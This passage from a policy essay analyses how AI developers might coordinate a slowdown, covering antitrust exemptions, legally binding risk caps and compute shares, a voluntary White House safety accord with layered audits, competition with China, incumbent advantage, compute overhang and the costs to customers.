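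Amodei had asked the government to mediate or to waive the competition rules. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman wanted federal safety rules but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" (quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Tom's Hardware). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had nevertheless approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption by early October.

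Current and former officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor, Lina Khan, also rejected special treatment for AI. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine joint work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

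Woodward pointed to a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. Developers could share information on jailbreaks, incidents and defensive methods in the same way. The statement doesn't cover release dates or the pace of development, so it leaves the central legal problem unsolved.

A company can also ask the antitrust division for a business review letter, which tells it whether the division intends to challenge a plan. The division relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). That letter had lasted 39 years, which is long enough to be useful to a developer planning its next two models. A letter wouldn't stop customers from suing, but a court might find the division's reasoning persuasive.

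In mid-November, most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but would have welcomed guidance. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out.

### Limits with legal force

If a law sets the limit, developers don't have to make an agreement with one another, so most of the competition problem disappears. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options that the AI Futures Project has proposed:

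| Option | Example | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on stronger models | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its compute |
| Older models for research | Researchers use models that are nine months old | Which models the researchers use |
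| Cap on risk | 1% a month for each company | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The last option relies on safety cases, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would stop a company from exceeding the cap. In the project's worked example, this reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

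Even under the cap, three companies that each stayed at 1% a month for a year would together create about a 30% chance of catastrophe, if their risks added up. Assessors would also have to estimate very small probabilities of something that has never happened, and a company could challenge any figure that delayed a valuable model.

Investors would probably prefer a rule on compute shares to a cap on risk, because the rule would give them a known development schedule to plan around, while a cap doesn't fix the length of the delay. But the rule doesn't limit the danger. A government may want to cap the danger and also guarantee that no advance arrives more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead, but it can't easily promise both. Gan shows that whether it can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

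In Gan's scenario, the last model of the takeoff period would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without new safety knowledge. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline leaves 30 months, 12 more than development at full speed takes. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, devoting all compute to it for the full 30 months would not be enough, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

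Developers must also take the extra compute for safety from other uses. In the paper on allocation, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from research on stronger models. If customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive during the takeoff period, and the developer does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and every new capability still arrives on its original date. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

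Taking compute from customers reduces revenue, which investors would notice at once, while taking it from capability research delays the next model. Gan finds that cutting research harms customers less than cutting their compute when capability research uses more than about 64% of the total, because a cut of a given size then causes less delay. In one developer's accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which matches Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026. That share also includes safety work, free access and the company's own use of its models, so Anthropic's capability research may be above or below the 64% threshold.

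Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's AI Act limits how fast a company may develop its next model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an audit. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks.

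### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document on safety controls. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* names Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own models as well as funding other developers, did not sign. Each signatory promised four layers of control:

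1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, with attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

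The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no penalties, although it states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on what to examine.

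Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it leaves each company free to choose its speed, and each still gains as much as before by getting ahead. At best, the audits could lead companies to do more safety work. But in the earlier simulation, even when every developer devoted 25% of its compute to safety, the risk fell only from 75% to 53.6%, because developers also raced faster.

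Audits might instead make safety research more productive, for instance by showing which methods work. If each month of research gave 25% more protection and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the racing developers speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Gan finds that for larger improvements, this speedup cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. Turning the four layers into law would not change this result, since the law would still not limit speed.

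These figures measure the effect of more safety research, not of the audits. An auditor may find a hole in a company's monitoring that the company would have missed even with a larger research budget, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. If enough such discoveries prevented accidents, Gan's calculation would understate the benefit of the accord.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He had resisted a coordinated slowdown two weeks before signing, which shows how much more easily developers agree on audits than on speed. The accord also put Meta and Nvidia under the same terms as the companies whose leaders had called for pacing. A binding limit imposed at once would have no inspectors to enforce it, whereas a later government could build on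 regular meetings and working auditors.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives another reason to value the accord, but only if auditors share some of what they learn. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results or show them to rivals. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work while its competitors remain unaware that its internal models are six months ahead of its public ones. Auditors could usefully report each developer's most capable internal model to a government office. That would shorten the period in which a company can race without being noticed, even without a limit on speed. Exchanging this information at the regular meetings would be riskier because, as Gan notes, the meetings themselves may raise competition concerns.

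### Foreign rivals

Opponents of a slowdown most often point to China. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most advanced models may come from companies that American rules don't cover. Axios reports that US developers and officials worry about this because Chinese open-weight models are already closing the gap with American ones.

The size of its lead determines how long the leading country can slow down alone. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On this estimate, a slowdown of weeks or a few months would be safe, but a longer one would need China's participation. Length matters because, in Gan's racing model, a common rule that caps delay at 12 months removes much less of the danger than one with no deadline.

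Another of Gan's papers, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), considers an agreement between two countries. Both benefit if they both hold back, but a country that does so alone is exposed and can even raise the total risk. The agreement lasts only while each country would have time to respond after discovering that the other had cheated. As AI development accelerates, that time shrinks and the countries need closer monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than they are willing to pay. The agreement ends sooner when the two are nearly equal, because a small secret advance is then enough to take the lead.

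China would have to want such an agreement. Its state media treated Amodei's proposal as a response to Chinese competition, partly because he wrote in his essay about widening America's lead. According to Tom's Hardware, China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A rival has little reason to join an agreement that requires it to accept second place. American developers may therefore have to choose between using a slowdown to protect their lead and using it to reduce the shared danger.

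### Protection for the companies already in front

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. A slowdown would benefit a developer that fears being overtaken, and a company with $131.7 billion in reserves can afford to comply with expensive safety rules more easily than a newcomer can. The European Union's chief competition official has made the related argument that competition reduces the risk from AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

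The severity of the problem depends on how the rule is designed. If every developer must cut its research by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same and the leader benefits. If the rule limits only models beyond the current frontier, smaller companies can continue at full speed until they catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement. A threshold based on compute would exempt most start-ups entirely. Leaders would gain much less from this kind of rule, so their willingness to accept it would be a good test of their motives.

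In Gan's model, each additional developer makes the others race harder, so a rule that helped newcomers could make a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain. That is a reason for a government to set the limit, since it can bind any number of companies without their agreement.

### Unused compute and a later jump

Developers would keep receiving chips during a slowdown. When it ended, they could use all of them at once, and capability might jump faster than it would have grown without the slowdown. With compute doubling every six months, developers would have four times as much after a year's pause. If they then put half of it into research, a rough estimate using Gan's formula for development time is that the takeoff period would last about 11 months instead of 18. The pause would delay the end of takeoff by only about five months, and society would have less time to adjust to each new model.

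AI progress would jump after a pause only if the limit on research disappeared when the pause ended. A developer that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. The extra chips would therefore be an advantage if research stayed limited after the pause. During the pause, Anthropic could sell much of the capacity, since it has had more demand from customers than it could serve, and the income would help pay its computing bills.

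Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever developers do. If investors expected a lasting limit, they would probably finance fewer data centres, and the later jump would be smaller. If everyone expected the pause to end on a fixed date, investors would have no reason to finance fewer.

### The benefits that people would lose

Slower development would delay any benefits of the next models, such as finding treatments for diseases. It would also cost investors money. Roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a long slowdown could reduce the savings of people who own no shares in Anthropic.

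Gan estimates how much customers would lose in the scenario with a risk cap and a deadline. Under Gan's plan, the developer first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows the original development schedule. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to be certain to work, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the smallest loss under any version of the plan is 4.1%.

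The cost looks small compared with a danger of that size, but it comes at a bad time for a company with bills to pay. Customers would receive nothing for the first two years in the more expensive version, and nothing for seven and a half months in the cheaper one. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing within 12 months, and OpenAI needs new investment even with its present sales. Neither could carry out such a plan without government money or a way to postpone its contracts. A slower schedule that kept existing models on sale would be easier to finance, but it would leave less compute for safety.

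The lost benefits will outweigh the added protection for anyone who thinks the danger is far below 75% or who expects safety research to achieve little until stronger models exist.
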